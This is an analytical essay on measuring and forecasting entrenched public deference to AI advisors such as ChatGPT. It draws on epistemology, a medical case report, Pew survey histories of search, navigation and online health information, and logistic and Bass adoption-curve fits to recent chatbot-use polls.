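# Forecasting when public deference to AI advisors becomes entrenched

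## What deference to AI advisors is, and when it counts as entrenched

An AI advisor is an AI system that people ask for information, judgement or a recommendation, such as ChatGPT or the AI summary above a page of search results. People ask these systems about illness, money, law and their private lives. In *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, the columnist Weinstock (2026) cites OpenAI's count of 40 million users who ask ChatGPT about health every day. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, cites early research in which AI models affect what people know and how they act. Some users defer, meaning they accept an answer in place of their own judgement, without checking it. A population's deference is entrenched when it persists after the reasons for it have weakened, because stopping has become difficult or impossible.

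Writers on the subject use "trust", "reliance", "dependence" and "lock-in" for overlapping things. A single medical case is enough to pull them apart.

### A man with double vision

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had several spells of double vision within four days of a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He first contacted the doctor who had performed the procedure, who considered the symptom a harmless after-effect and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, the man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. ChatGPT's answer was yes, with advice to inform his physician and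 a note that most such disturbances pass within a short time. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance, and the hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the case provides little evidence about how accurate chatbots are now. It is useful because the doctors recorded much of what the man was thinking.

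His *use* of the chatbot consisted of typing a question. His *trust* was an attitude, shown by his later remark that the answer had been a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment", whereas he found the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible. Either can occur without the other. His *deference* consisted of treating the answer as decisive and staying at home, against his own suspicion and his doctor's instruction.

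Even in this case, the man deferred partly to ChatGPT and partly to his own hopes. He went looking for reassurance, took the reassuring part of the answer and passed over the advice to tell his physician. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, it said a stroke was possible and urged the reader not to delay seeking care. A survey that asked the man whether he had followed AI advice would record only his deference to ChatGPT.

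*Dependence*, as philosophers use the word in "epistemic dependence", means needing someone or something else to know what one could not establish alone. The man could not scan his own brain, so he depended on somebody, but not on ChatGPT, because he had a doctor, a hospital and an ambulance within reach and used them the next day. *Entrenchment* applies to many people over time. It concerns whether he and millions like him could stop deferring to AI advisors, and what they would find if they did.

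None of these terms implies a mistake, as two happier stories illustrate. Whether a person defers depends on how they treat the answer, and the answer may be right. OpenAI's promotional account *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Lauren Bannon gave the chatbot months of symptoms and blood results, and it suggested Hashimoto's disease. An antibody test, scans and a biopsy followed, and the biopsy revealed thyroid cancer. She used the chatbot heavily but hardly deferred to it, because each step went through a test that did not rely on it. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* describes a family who credit ChatGPT with preventing that.

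### Why relying on others is usually sensible

A population can defer widely without having gone wrong. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the standard argument for this. Suppose that person A has evidence for some claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry, not evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, cannot judge its merits and does not fully understand it. In any complex culture people collectively know far more than one person could verify, so if only first-hand evidence counted, a culture would become less rational the more it learned. Someone who relied only on themselves in everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

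Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig also argues that a patient faced with conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. By that standard, the man with double vision deferred too little to his doctor, who had told him what to do if the symptom returned.

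Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse to defer, because an expert may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layperson has no rational way to choose between them and should suspend belief if possible.

How well the argument carries over to chatbots depends on two of its premises. Hardwig requires the chain of trust to end with someone who actually possesses the evidence. A chatbot's answer may rest on such people through several intermediaries, but the user often cannot tell who they are and has to rely on the system's track record instead. Hardwig also notes that bias matters less among peers, because they detect it by testing one another's arguments. Laypeople benefit from this checking without taking part in it. If specialists began to defer to chatbots too, each layperson's deference would feel just as reasonable as before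 but would have lost much of its support. This is a reason to study populations as well as individuals. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) does so with a theory in which the warrant for beliefs is spread across human collectives.

### Does an AI's answer replace one's own reasons or join them?

Philosophers who accept that deference can be rational disagree about what it involves. On the pre-emption view, an authority's judgement replaces one's own reasons on the question. Linda Zagzebski gave this view its best-known form in a 2012 book. According to Baril's review, *Epistemic Authority*, she counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities. A chatbot could then be an authority whether or not it has beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also argue that AI can be a source of authority and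 trust, but do not claim that it is an expert.

The main argument for pre-emption is that if an authority has a better track record than a person does, the person will be right most often by adopting its answer every time. Overruling it with their own opinion would lower their accuracy towards what they would achieve alone. On the total-evidence view, by contrast, the authority's answer is one strong reason that a person adds to the others they have.

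Each side is partly right, as a simple example shows. Suppose an advisor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a user does so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 66% of cases, and the shared answer is then right about 95% of the time (0.63 ÷ 0.66). In the other 34%, the advisor is right about 79% of the time (0.27 ÷ 0.34), so the user should side with the advisor whenever they disagree, which supports the pre-emption view. But the user's own opinion is still informative, because disagreement raises the chance that the advisor is wrong from 10% to about 21%. If the question is whether to go to hospital, that is a good reason to ask somebody else. A user who has stopped forming an opinion ends up with the same answers but can no longer tell when the advisor is more likely to be wrong.

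Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, surveys the objections to pre-emption. One is that authorities are not omniscient, and a layperson may hold a good reason that the authority has never considered. Another is that a person raised among fanatics will pick fanatics as authorities, and pre-emption will then leave them no way to escape those views. Moderate critics accept pre-emption in some cases, such as when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Lackey (2016), in *To preempt or not to preempt*, rejects both the policy of always adding an authority's reasons to one's own and the policy of always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's.

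Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that these objections are stronger when the authority is a machine. Its reasoning is opaque, it shows no hesitation or self-doubt, and its good record makes it easy for users to assume that it has already considered their own reasons. Under Lange's version of the total-evidence view, users should defer except in four situations, when they should withhold or revisit deference: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. At least two of the four applied to the man with double vision. Nobody had validated GPT-3.5 for emergency triage, and he did not mention the stroke he suspected in his question. A third arguably applied too, since his doctor had told him to seek care if the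 symptom returned.

In practice the two camps differ less than their slogans suggest. Lange's rule usually leads to deference, at least to systems that have earned it (he thinks few current ones have), and Zagzebski's followers can drop a doctor who one day prescribes 4,000 pills. They differ over whether users should keep making their own judgements while they defer. Under the total-evidence view they do, which Lange expects to slow the loss of expertise. That seems right, but the view is a rule about how people ought to treat advice, and Lange grants that it is demanding. People also need the skill the rule is meant to protect in order to follow it, since noticing that a system has missed something takes some competence in the subject. If reliance erodes that competence, calibrated reliance (accepting advice when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting it when it is not) gets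 harder as the need for it grows.

### Lock-in as a safety problem

In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Lee and colleagues define AI lock-in as a process in which excessive reliance on AI leads to deskilling, reduces people's capacity to function independently, and creates vulnerabilities when systems fail or an attacker compromises them. They do not address whether any single act of deference is justified. They think lock-in affects individuals, societies and nations, and that service outages or geopolitical conflict could make it far worse. They argue that AI safety research has concentrated on making systems behave well and on regulating effects such as unemployment, and has neglected dependence itself.

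The argument is strong because it applies even when the AI's advice is always right. People who can no longer manage without the AI are still helpless when it goes offline. The argument is weaker as evidence that lock-in is already under way, since Kim and colleagues work largely from scenarios. Their definition also combines losing a skill with having no alternative to the AI, which can occur separately. A town with one chatbot and no doctor is vulnerable to an outage even if nobody has lost a skill, and a navigator who can no longer read a map may have other ways of getting home.

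"Lock-in" and "entrenchment" can also describe beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues, uses "lock-in" to mean that false beliefs become fixed as AI models learn people's opinions and feed them back. Lange's "epistemic entrenchment" refers to people stuck in a community with corrupt standards of belief. Entrenched reliance is different, because a population could depend completely on AI advisors while its opinions changed every week.

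### A test in three parts

A working test of entrenched reliance asks whether three statements hold of a population, for a given kind of question:

1. People could not easily do without the advisor.
2. They would not leave if it got worse.
3. Removing it would not restore the earlier state.

The first statement is about what happens in practice, regardless of people's formal rights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, describes organisations that keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. Fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures all make it easier to stop using the system. The equivalents for a patient are simpler, such as a clinic that answers the telephone or a relative who can recognise a stroke.

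Entrenchment can be understood as lock-in, which *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines as a stricter form of path dependency in which a past choice puts later alternatives out of reach. Moving from one chatbot to another does not count as leaving, because the person still relies on AI advice. Staying with a worse advisor does not always show entrenchment either, since the alternatives may be worse still. It then depends on how the alternatives became worse. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that interprets patients' growing reliance on chatbots as a sign of failures in access to care. If that is correct, many of these patients had poor alternatives before they opened a chatbot. They may find it hard to do without one, but they would presumably leave if a doctor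 became available, so their reliance reflects unmet need rather than entrenchment. It would become entrenchment if clinics closed because their patients had switched to chatbots, or if people stopped thinking of a doctor as somebody to ask.

The third statement describes what physicists and economists call hysteresis, where reversing a cause does not reverse its effect. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of human skill alongside AI, gives an extreme example in which a society that delegates a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. That figure follows from the model's assumptions, and the paper lists slow recovery after AI's removal among its untested predictions. Hysteresis is the hardest part of the test to observe directly, because people rarely remove a popular technology on purpose and outages end too soon to show much.

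Deference can pass the test for entrenchment without being harmful. Deference to modern medicine would probably pass it. Entrenchment is dangerous when the advisor goes wrong and too few people independent of it can still notice.

### What adoption figures leave out

Electric light is close to universal in rich countries, but wide use alone does not show deference. People who use electric light are not accepting an opinion in place of their own. Electric light may be entrenched as infrastructure, but a count of households that have it cannot show this on its own, because it does not measure what people would do without it.

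Figures for chatbot use have the same gap. A daily count of people with health questions would include Lauren Bannon and the man with double vision, as well as Weinstock, who asked ChatGPT about a blood test at a weekend because her doctor was offline. Only the man is known to have stayed away from a hospital because of the answer. Or suppose that 80% of people in one country use AI advice and a tenth of those users accept it unchecked, while in another country 20% use it and half of them accept it unchecked. The second country has a smaller share of users but a larger share of people who defer, 10% of the population against 8%.

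A forecast of entrenchment therefore needs five quantities. The extent of deference is measured by how many people use AI advice and how many accept it unchecked. The unaided skill people retain affects whether they could manage during an outage and how much would come back if the advisor went away.

The fourth quantity is what alternatives to AI advisors remain, and chatbots' answers often rely on them. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to challenge the answers of 14 AI models. On health advice, 57% of the models' replies deferred to an outside expert or source, often by recommending a doctor. That recommendation is a safeguard only for people who can get an appointment.

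The last is how strongly people copy one another. Hardwig's layperson finds a good cardiologist by asking other physicians, and most people similarly ask around to decide whether a source needs checking. That works as long as the people they ask have some independent basis for their opinion. If a neighbour trusts the chatbot because everyone else seems to, asking the neighbour makes people more confident without giving them new information.

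## How search engines, satellite navigation and online medical advice spread

Search engines, satellite navigation and online medical information are the nearest precedents for AI advisors. In each case, people began asking a machine what they had previously asked a book, a map or another person. American pollsters tracked this change for years, measuring both reach, the share of a population that uses a tool, and frequency, how often its users turn to it. Frequency can keep rising after reach stops growing. Reach depends partly on the carrier, meaning whatever people must already have to use the tool, such as an internet connection or a smartphone.

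### Search engines

The share of all US adults who used search engines rose from 52% in January 2002 to 73% in February 2012, according to Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012). Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, interviewed 2,253 adults for the 2012 figure, which has a margin of error of two percentage points.

Most of the growth in search engine use between 2002 and 2012 came from the spread of the internet. In tracking surveys by Pew Research Center, the share of all adults who used search engines rose 21 points, from about 52% to 73%. Among adults who were online, it rose from 85% to 91%. Dividing the figures for all adults by those for online adults gives the share of adults who were online, about 61% in 2002 and 80% in 2012. Access therefore grew by a factor of 1.31, and use among people with access by a factor of only 1.07. On a logarithmic scale, access accounts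 for roughly four-fifths of the growth.

Daily use of search engines kept growing after the great majority of people online had become searchers. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Search Engine Use* (2008) reports that 49% of internet users searched on a typical day in May 2008, 69% more than in January 2002, which implies a 2002 figure of about 29%. The figure was still only 30% in 2004, then nearly doubled to 59% by 2012. The share of all adults who searched on a typical day rose from about 18% in 2002 to about 47% in 2012, a 2.7-fold increase, while reach grew 1.4-fold.

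Faster connections probably helped search engines spread. In 2000, 5% of American households had broadband, compared with 57% by the end of 2008, and an always-connected computer makes it easier to look things up. If so, internet access limited how often people searched as well as how many people could.

Pew Research Center's "typical day" figure includes anyone who searched the day before, even if they search only every other day. In 2012 it corresponds to about 65% of search users. When Pew asked the same users how often they searched, 54% said at least once a day. The two results are compatible, but only the second measures a daily habit.

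Trust hardly changed over the same period. Search engines were called a fair and unbiased source of information by 68% of search users in 2004 and 66% in 2012. In the 2012 survey, 28% said all or almost all of the information they found was accurate or trustworthy, and another 45% said most of it was. But 41% had met conflicting results and been unable to work out which was correct, and 34% had discovered that critical information was missing. These experiences evidently did not put them off, and only 4% thought the quality of results was getting worse.

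Trust was therefore high before searching became a daily habit, and it rose no further as daily use doubled. Chatbot use may likewise grow without a rise in trust, so a forecaster who waits for that rise may miss the growth. Searchers did become more confident in themselves. The share who were very confident in their search abilities rose from 48% to 56%, and the share who said they always found what they were looking for rose from 17% to 29%. Neither answer measures skill, since someone who stops at the first plausible result will also report having found what they wanted.

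### Navigation by phone

The navigation series is shorter and messier. According to Pew Research Center's *Three-quarters of smartphone owners use location-based services*, 23% of US adults used their phones to get information based on their location in May 2011, and 41% did in February 2012. The question covered both directions and recommendations, so a person who looked up nearby restaurants would count. Because it left out dedicated satellite navigation units in cars, the series starts some way into the technology's history.

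The jump of 18 points in nine months came from growth in smartphone ownership and in the share of smartphone owners who used location services, which rose from 55% in 2011 to 74% in 2012. In spring 2013, Pew Research Center's *Location-Based Services* found that share still at 74%, while smartphone ownership had reached 56% of adults, up from 45% in September 2012. At that rate of use, the increase in ownership would raise the share of adults using location services on smartphones from 33% to 41%. (The 41% for early 2012 must include people with simpler phones, since too few adults owned smartphones to account for it.) Once use among owners had leveled off, location services on smartphones could reach more adults only as fast as people bought the phones.

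By April 2012, 65% of smartphone owners had used turn-by-turn navigation for driving directions, and 15% did so on a typical day. *The smartphone* (Anderson and Smith, 2015) reports that 67% used it at least occasionally in 2015 and 31% frequently. The 65% counts everyone who had ever tried it, so it isn't directly comparable with the 67%. In 2015 only 16% said they never used it, so the comparable share had probably risen to more than 80%. Frequency of use probably rose too, as it did for search, but the evidence is much thinner, and "frequently" can't be converted into days per week.

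Anderson and Smith also found that 52% of owners who navigated by phone at least occasionally described the phone as something they couldn't live without, compared with 34% of those who rarely or never navigated with it. The problem people most often reported when caught without their phone was finding their way. These findings come close to meeting the first part of the test for entrenchment, that people could not easily do without the tool. The comparison is loose, though, because young adults navigate by phone more than older adults and may be attached to their phones for other reasons. It also doesn't show whether drivers' spatial memory had suffered.

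Pew's figures on trust in this technology concern privacy, not the accuracy of the directions. As of April 2012, 35% of adults who used phone apps had at some point switched off location tracking. Use of location services among smartphone owners still held steady.

### Online medical information

The share of American adults who looked for health information online rose from 25% in 2000 to 61% by the end of 2008, while the share with internet access rose from 46% to 74%, according to earlier research cited in *Use of the Internet for Health Information* (Cohen and Adams, 2011). Growth then seems to have stopped, as Pew Research Center's *Health Online 2013* (2013) reports 59% for September 2012, although internet access had risen to 81%.

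Part of that plateau is an artefact of a change in Pew's question. Earlier surveys set no time limit, whereas the 2012 survey asked about the past 12 months. On the narrower topic of a specific disease or medical problem, 66% of internet users in 2010 said they had ever looked online, and 55% in 2012 said they had done so in the past year. Some people who would have answered yes to the old question answered no to the new one, so the surveys could have missed a real increase between 2008 and 2012.

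The US health statistics agency runs its own household survey, and its numbers start much lower. In 2009 the survey asked people whether they had ever used computers to look up health information and, if so, whether they had done so in the past 12 months. *QuickStats* (Cohen and Adams) reports 45.5% for that year and 46.5% for 2011, which is not a significant difference. *Examining Individuals’ Use of the Internet for Health Care Activities Over Time* (Junkins, Zahan and Neyens, 2025) uses the same survey and reports a rise from 42.8% in 2012 to 55.2% in 2018, with an odd dip of nearly five points in 2014. *Health Information Technology Use Among Adults* (Wang and Cohen, 2023) gives 58.5% for the second half of 2022. By then the question referred to "the Internet" instead of "computers", which may have added people who searched only on a phone.

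| Who was asked, and about what period | Share who looked for health information online |
|---|---|
| US adults, telephone poll, no time limit | 25% (2000), 61% (2008) |
| US adults, telephone poll, past 12 months | 59% (2012) |
| US adults, federal household survey, past 12 months | 45.5% (2009), 46.5% (2011), 55.2% (2018), 58.5% (late 2022) |
| EU residents aged 16–74, past three months | 34% (2010), 55% (2020), 60% (2025) |

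The federal series suggests that growth slowed but didn't stop. It rose about one percentage point a year between 2009 and 2022, whereas the polls rose more than four points a year between 2000 and 2008. "Levelled off near 60%" fairly describes where Americans ended up, but they took longer to get there than the polls alone imply.

Internet access explains the early use of online medical advice well, but the recent ceiling on use poorly. In 2009, 73.8% of college graduates aged 25 to 64 had looked up health information online in the past year, compared with 13.8% of people who had not finished high school. In 2022, 93.3% of adults had internet access, but about 35% of all adults had access and did not look up health information online. Age still mattered, with 67.2% of people aged 30 to 44 looking it up, compared with 36.3% of those aged 75 and over. But even among adults under 30, the share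 was only 62.7%. Presumably many people have no medical question in a given year, or ask somebody they know.

The share of people who look for health information online can also rise well above 60%. In 2020, 77% of people in Finland had done so within three months, against an EU average of 55%, according to Cyprus Mail's *More Cypriots turning to internet for health info* (2021). The share in Cyprus had risen 40 points in a decade, and by 2025 it had reached 80% for physical health alone, according to SigmaLive's *Cypriots lead EU in online health information use, Eurostat says*. Surveys of the same country can differ nearly as much as countries do. *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2026) cites another American survey from 2022, in which 85% of internet users had looked for health information in the past year. The federal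 figures for that year work out at 63% of people with internet access. The choice of survey question can therefore move the ceiling of a fitted curve by 20 points.

### Whether people still went to the doctor

By 2012, 35% of US adults had gone online to work out what condition they or someone else had. Of these, 53% talked to a medical professional about what they found, which was at least a limited form of checking, and 46% did not. Not all of the 46% deferred to a website, since some will have disbelieved what they read or got better.

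People who saw a clinician after diagnosing themselves online were often told they were right. Of everyone who had tried to diagnose a condition online, 41% said a professional confirmed their suspicion, 18% said the professional disagreed or offered a different opinion, and 35% never sought a professional opinion. Among those who did, about seven in ten got at least partial confirmation. These figures are self-reported, and people may forget their wrong guesses. Still, such confirmation could encourage people to skip the appointment next time.

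People mostly still consulted clinicians about serious illness. In their last serious health issue, 70% of adults turned to a health professional, 60% to friends and family, and 24% to people with the same condition. Fox (2013), who led the survey, wrote in *Health Online 2013* that "clinicians are still central." Similarly, federal data reported by Junkins and colleagues show that the share of adults who went to a clinic or doctor's office when sick was 80% in 2012 and 82% in 2018, while online searching for health information rose by 12 points.

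Minor complaints may be different. Heumann and Steinhubl (2025), in *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms*, compared American search volumes with visits to doctors and hospitals from 2004 to 2019. Searches for "cough" rose by 208% and visits for coughs fell by 41.5%, after adjustment for population. For sore throat, searches rose by 290% and visits fell by 40%. Stomach pain did not follow this pattern. Searches for it grew the most, by 490%, but visits stayed about level.

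Heumann and Steinhubl also ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. With their more cautious method of filling gaps in the visit data, searches helped predict visits only for cough. They also suggest that people may have stayed away because of cost or poor access and searched because they had no better option. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 33% of respondents said that they or a relative had put off treatment because of cost. The study cannot separate the effects of cost and poor access from any reduction in visits caused by search engines.

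Surveys cited in Heumann and Steinhubl's 2026 review found that 61% of Americans went online first with a health question in 2008 and 74% did in 2017. Doctors lost some of these first enquiries but kept the serious cases. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the people running medicine also fell, by about 13 points between 1990 and 2022, to 33%. Heumann and Steinhubl think it unlikely that the internet directly caused this decline. They blame cost and access, which also send people online.

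### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Nearly all American adults were already online when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so chatbots did not have to wait for people to get connected, as online health information did, or to buy smartphones, as phone navigation did. A poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in June 2026, up from 17% two years earlier, as Becker's reported in *29% of US adults use AI for health information monthly*. Monthly use therefore rose by six percentage points a year. Online health searching rose by between four and five points a year in its fastest period, even though the survey question counted anyone who had ever searched. Education also seems to matter less than it did for the earlier technologies. Heumann and Steinhubl cite a survey from early 2025 in which half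 the population used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with little variation by education or socioeconomic status.

Rapid early adoption is weak evidence of how many people will eventually use a technology. The share of people searching for health information online levelled off far below the share with internet access, and chatbot use for health could do the same if people have only so many medical questions. But people can ask chatbots any kind of question, so overall chatbot use is more comparable to the use of search engines, which about nine in ten people online were using by 2012.

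Companies also build chatbots into products that people already use, which makes adoption harder to see. Someone who types a symptom into Google may get an AI summary without having decided to consult an AI. The 2026 questionnaire for the National Cancer Institute's *Health Information National Trends Survey* asks Americans how often they use AI tools such as ChatGPT to find health information, and tells them not to count the summaries above search results. A person who reads those summaries every day but never opens a chatbot can truthfully answer "never", so an adoption curve fitted to the survey will miss them.

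The trust figures for search are a poor guide to trust in chatbots, because the two kinds of user trust different things. In the years Pew studied, a search engine mainly returned a list of pages, and the user still had to pick one and decide whether to believe it. The 41% who found contradictory results and could not resolve them at least knew that their sources disagreed. A chatbot merges many sources into one reply, which may or may not include their disagreements. Heumann and Steinhubl warn that fluent, coherent text can persuade people even when it is wrong.

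Satellite navigation is the better precedent for AI advisors in this respect, because it also makes the choice itself and gives one instruction at a time. But drivers usually learn within the hour whether the route was good. A patient who reads that a symptom is harmless may not find out whether that was true for months, so bad advice does less to correct a patient's trust than a bad route does to correct a driver's.

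The resilience of doctors is the most reassuring part of the record, but it is also the part that depends most on the limits of search engines. Search engines left users to interpret what they found, and 38% of searchers in 2012 had at some point felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. They needed a clinician to explain it. A chatbot can do some of that explaining, and it answers follow-up questions at no extra charge. Heumann and Steinhubl expect chatbots to displace clinicians further as the first point of contact, because they match the web on cost and access and are better at making people feel heard. Patients will still need a professional for a prescription, a scan or an operation, but they may have less reason to see one just to check what they found online, as 53% of online diagnosers did in 2012.

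## Fitting an adoption curve to chatbot use

Search engines, phone navigation and online medical advice spread quickly at first, then slowed and plateaued at very different levels of use. Forecasters usually describe this pattern with an S-shaped curve. American polls on chatbot use are good enough to fit such a curve, but not yet good enough to estimate the level at which use will plateau.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

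The most common S-shaped curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

A(t) is the share of the population that uses the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling on that share. The midpoint, t0, is the date when use reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The growth rate, r, sets how steep the curve is. While users are few, their number grows almost exponentially at the rate r. Percentage growth then slows as fewer people are left to adopt the technology.

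The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer durables, separates two reasons for starting:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 - F)

Here F is the share of eventual users who have already started, so A equals K times F, and dF/dt is how fast F grows. The remaining users, a share of 1 - F, start at a rate p for reasons unconnected with other users, such as an advertisement or a news story. The coefficient q measures imitation, or how strongly existing users draw others in. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q.

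In both models nobody ever stops using the technology.

### American use since 2023

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used a chatbot in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. About a quarter of adults used one daily, including 12% who used one several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Another 10% used one several times a week, and 15% less often. About half of chatbot users were therefore daily users. Search engines took many years to reach a similar level.

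The series for ChatGPT alone is longer. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) gives 18% for 2023, 23% for 2024, 34% for 2025 and 44% for 2026. An earlier Pew poll, quoted in infoDOCKET's *Pew Research* (2023), found in March 2023 that 14% had used it for work, learning or entertainment.

Chatbot use kept growing after February 2026, at least for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share who never get news from chatbots fell from 75% in 2025 to 65% in August 2026. Most of those who do get news from chatbots do so rarely.

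Worldwide user counts come from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people presumably use both, so adding the figures would count them twice. Neither figure translates directly into a share of any population.

### Two futures from the same two readings

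The last two ChatGPT readings, 34% and 44%, are almost exactly a year apart. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so two readings can fix r and t0 only after somebody has chosen K. Rearranging the formula makes the calculation easy:

ln(A / (K - A)) = r(t - t0)

Suppose first that everyone will eventually use ChatGPT, so K is 100%. The left side is ln(34/66) = -0.66 in February 2025 and ln(44/56) = -0.24 in February 2026. It rose by 0.42 in one year, so r is about 0.42 a year. At that rate it reaches zero, the curve's midpoint, 0.24/0.42 = 0.57 years after February 2026, in September 2026. At 90% of the ceiling the left side equals ln(9), or 2.20, which it reaches after another 2.20/0.42 = 5.2 years, near the end of 2031.

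If K is 60%, the two values become ln(34/26) = 0.27 and ln(44/16) = 1.01, so r is about 0.74. The midpoint was then in autumn 2024, and the curve reaches 54% of adults, which is 90% of its ceiling, in autumn 2027.

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate r, per year | 90% of the ceiling | Forecast for February 2027 | Forecast for February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.74 | 54% of adults, autumn 2027 | 51% | 55% |
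| 80% | 0.50 | 72% of adults, early 2030 | 54% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.42 | 90% of adults, end of 2031 | 55% | 65% |

Growth is nearly over in one of these forecasts and has just passed its fastest point in another. The forecast with the lower ceiling has the faster growth rate, so a fast rate is easy to misread as a sign that a technology is taking over. Next February's poll will probably not show which forecast is right, because the forecasts for that month differ by only three or four points and carry forward errors from the earlier readings. By February 2028, the highest and lowest forecasts are about nine points apart.

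Pew's 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. If the 2025 survey had a similar margin, the true rise could have been anywhere from about 8 to 12 points. From sampling error alone, then, the curve with a 100% ceiling could reach 90% anywhere between autumn 2030 and autumn 2033.

### Do the earlier readings favour one ceiling?

At first sight, the curve with a 60% ceiling fits Pew's earlier surveys better. Extended backwards, it gives 17% for July 2023 and 23% for early 2024, where Pew found 18% and 23%. The curve with a 100% ceiling gives 21% and 25%.

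That comparison is biased against the higher ceiling because it forces both curves exactly through the last two readings and leaves all the error in the first two. Fitting all four readings together spreads the error out. A ceiling of 60% then gives fitted values of 18%, 23%, 34% and 44%, and a ceiling of 100% gives 18%, 23%, 33% and 45%. The best-fitting ceiling is near 70%, but every ceiling from 60% to 100% comes within about a point of all four readings. So does a straight line that rises ten points a year with no ceiling.

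Neither model fits ChatGPT's first months well. The two logistic curves imply that 12% or 17% of American adults were already using it on the day of its release in November 2022. The Bass model can start from zero on that day, but it then grows too slowly. With a 60% ceiling, fitting it to the last two readings gives p of about 0.27 and q of about 0.34, and puts use at only 10% of adults by July 2023, when the true figure was about 18%. With a 100% ceiling, q is negative, which would mean that each new user made other people less likely to start. More plausibly, many people tried ChatGPT out of curiosity in its first months, and use then spread more steadily. A forecaster could add a separate launch effect to the model, but with only four readings, no data would be left to test it.

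### What non-users say they will do

Forecasters can check the curve against people's stated intentions, which do not depend on its shape. Of the 51% of adults who use no chatbot, about 21% told Pew they were likely to use one within 12 months. If all of them did, and no current user stopped, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise by about 11 percentage points, to nearly 60%.

The question covers a single year, so 60% is a forecast for February 2027 and doesn't support a 60% ceiling. A logistic curve through Pew's 33% and 49% for the use of any chatbot also gives 60% for that month if its ceiling is 100%, and 55% if its ceiling is 60%. Taken at face value, the intentions fit the higher ceiling better.

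These stated intentions deserve little weight either way. Most of the 21% said only "somewhat likely". Counting just the 5% who were extremely or very likely gives a total of about 52%, while adding the 12% who were unsure to the full 21% gives about 66%. People often fail to do what they say they will, and they can also start using a chatbot without planning to, when one is added to their phone or office software. Nobody can check these answers until the 12 months are up.

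Non-users' expectations about future use are perhaps more informative about the ceiling. Among non-users, 40% (a fifth of all adults) said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the coming year. If none of them changed their minds and everyone else started, the ceiling would be about 80%, but some will presumably change their minds. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% privacy and 45% inaccurate answers, but 29% gave not knowing how to use a chatbot, which they could quickly learn from a relative. Around a quarter of non-users had never heard of chatbots.

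Groups that started early may better indicate where use will level off. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025) shows use among adults under 30 rising from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Over the following year, use rose in every older age group but not among adults under 30. A ceiling near 60% is therefore plausible for ChatGPT alone.

A ceiling below 60% looks too low for chatbots as a whole. By February 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used a chatbot, as did 66% of people with high incomes and 70% of Asian Americans. The average could still settle below 60% if older people never caught up, since only 23% of those aged 65 and over used one. But people in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with those in their twenties, and today's young users will presumably keep the habit as they age.

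### Why the surveys disagree

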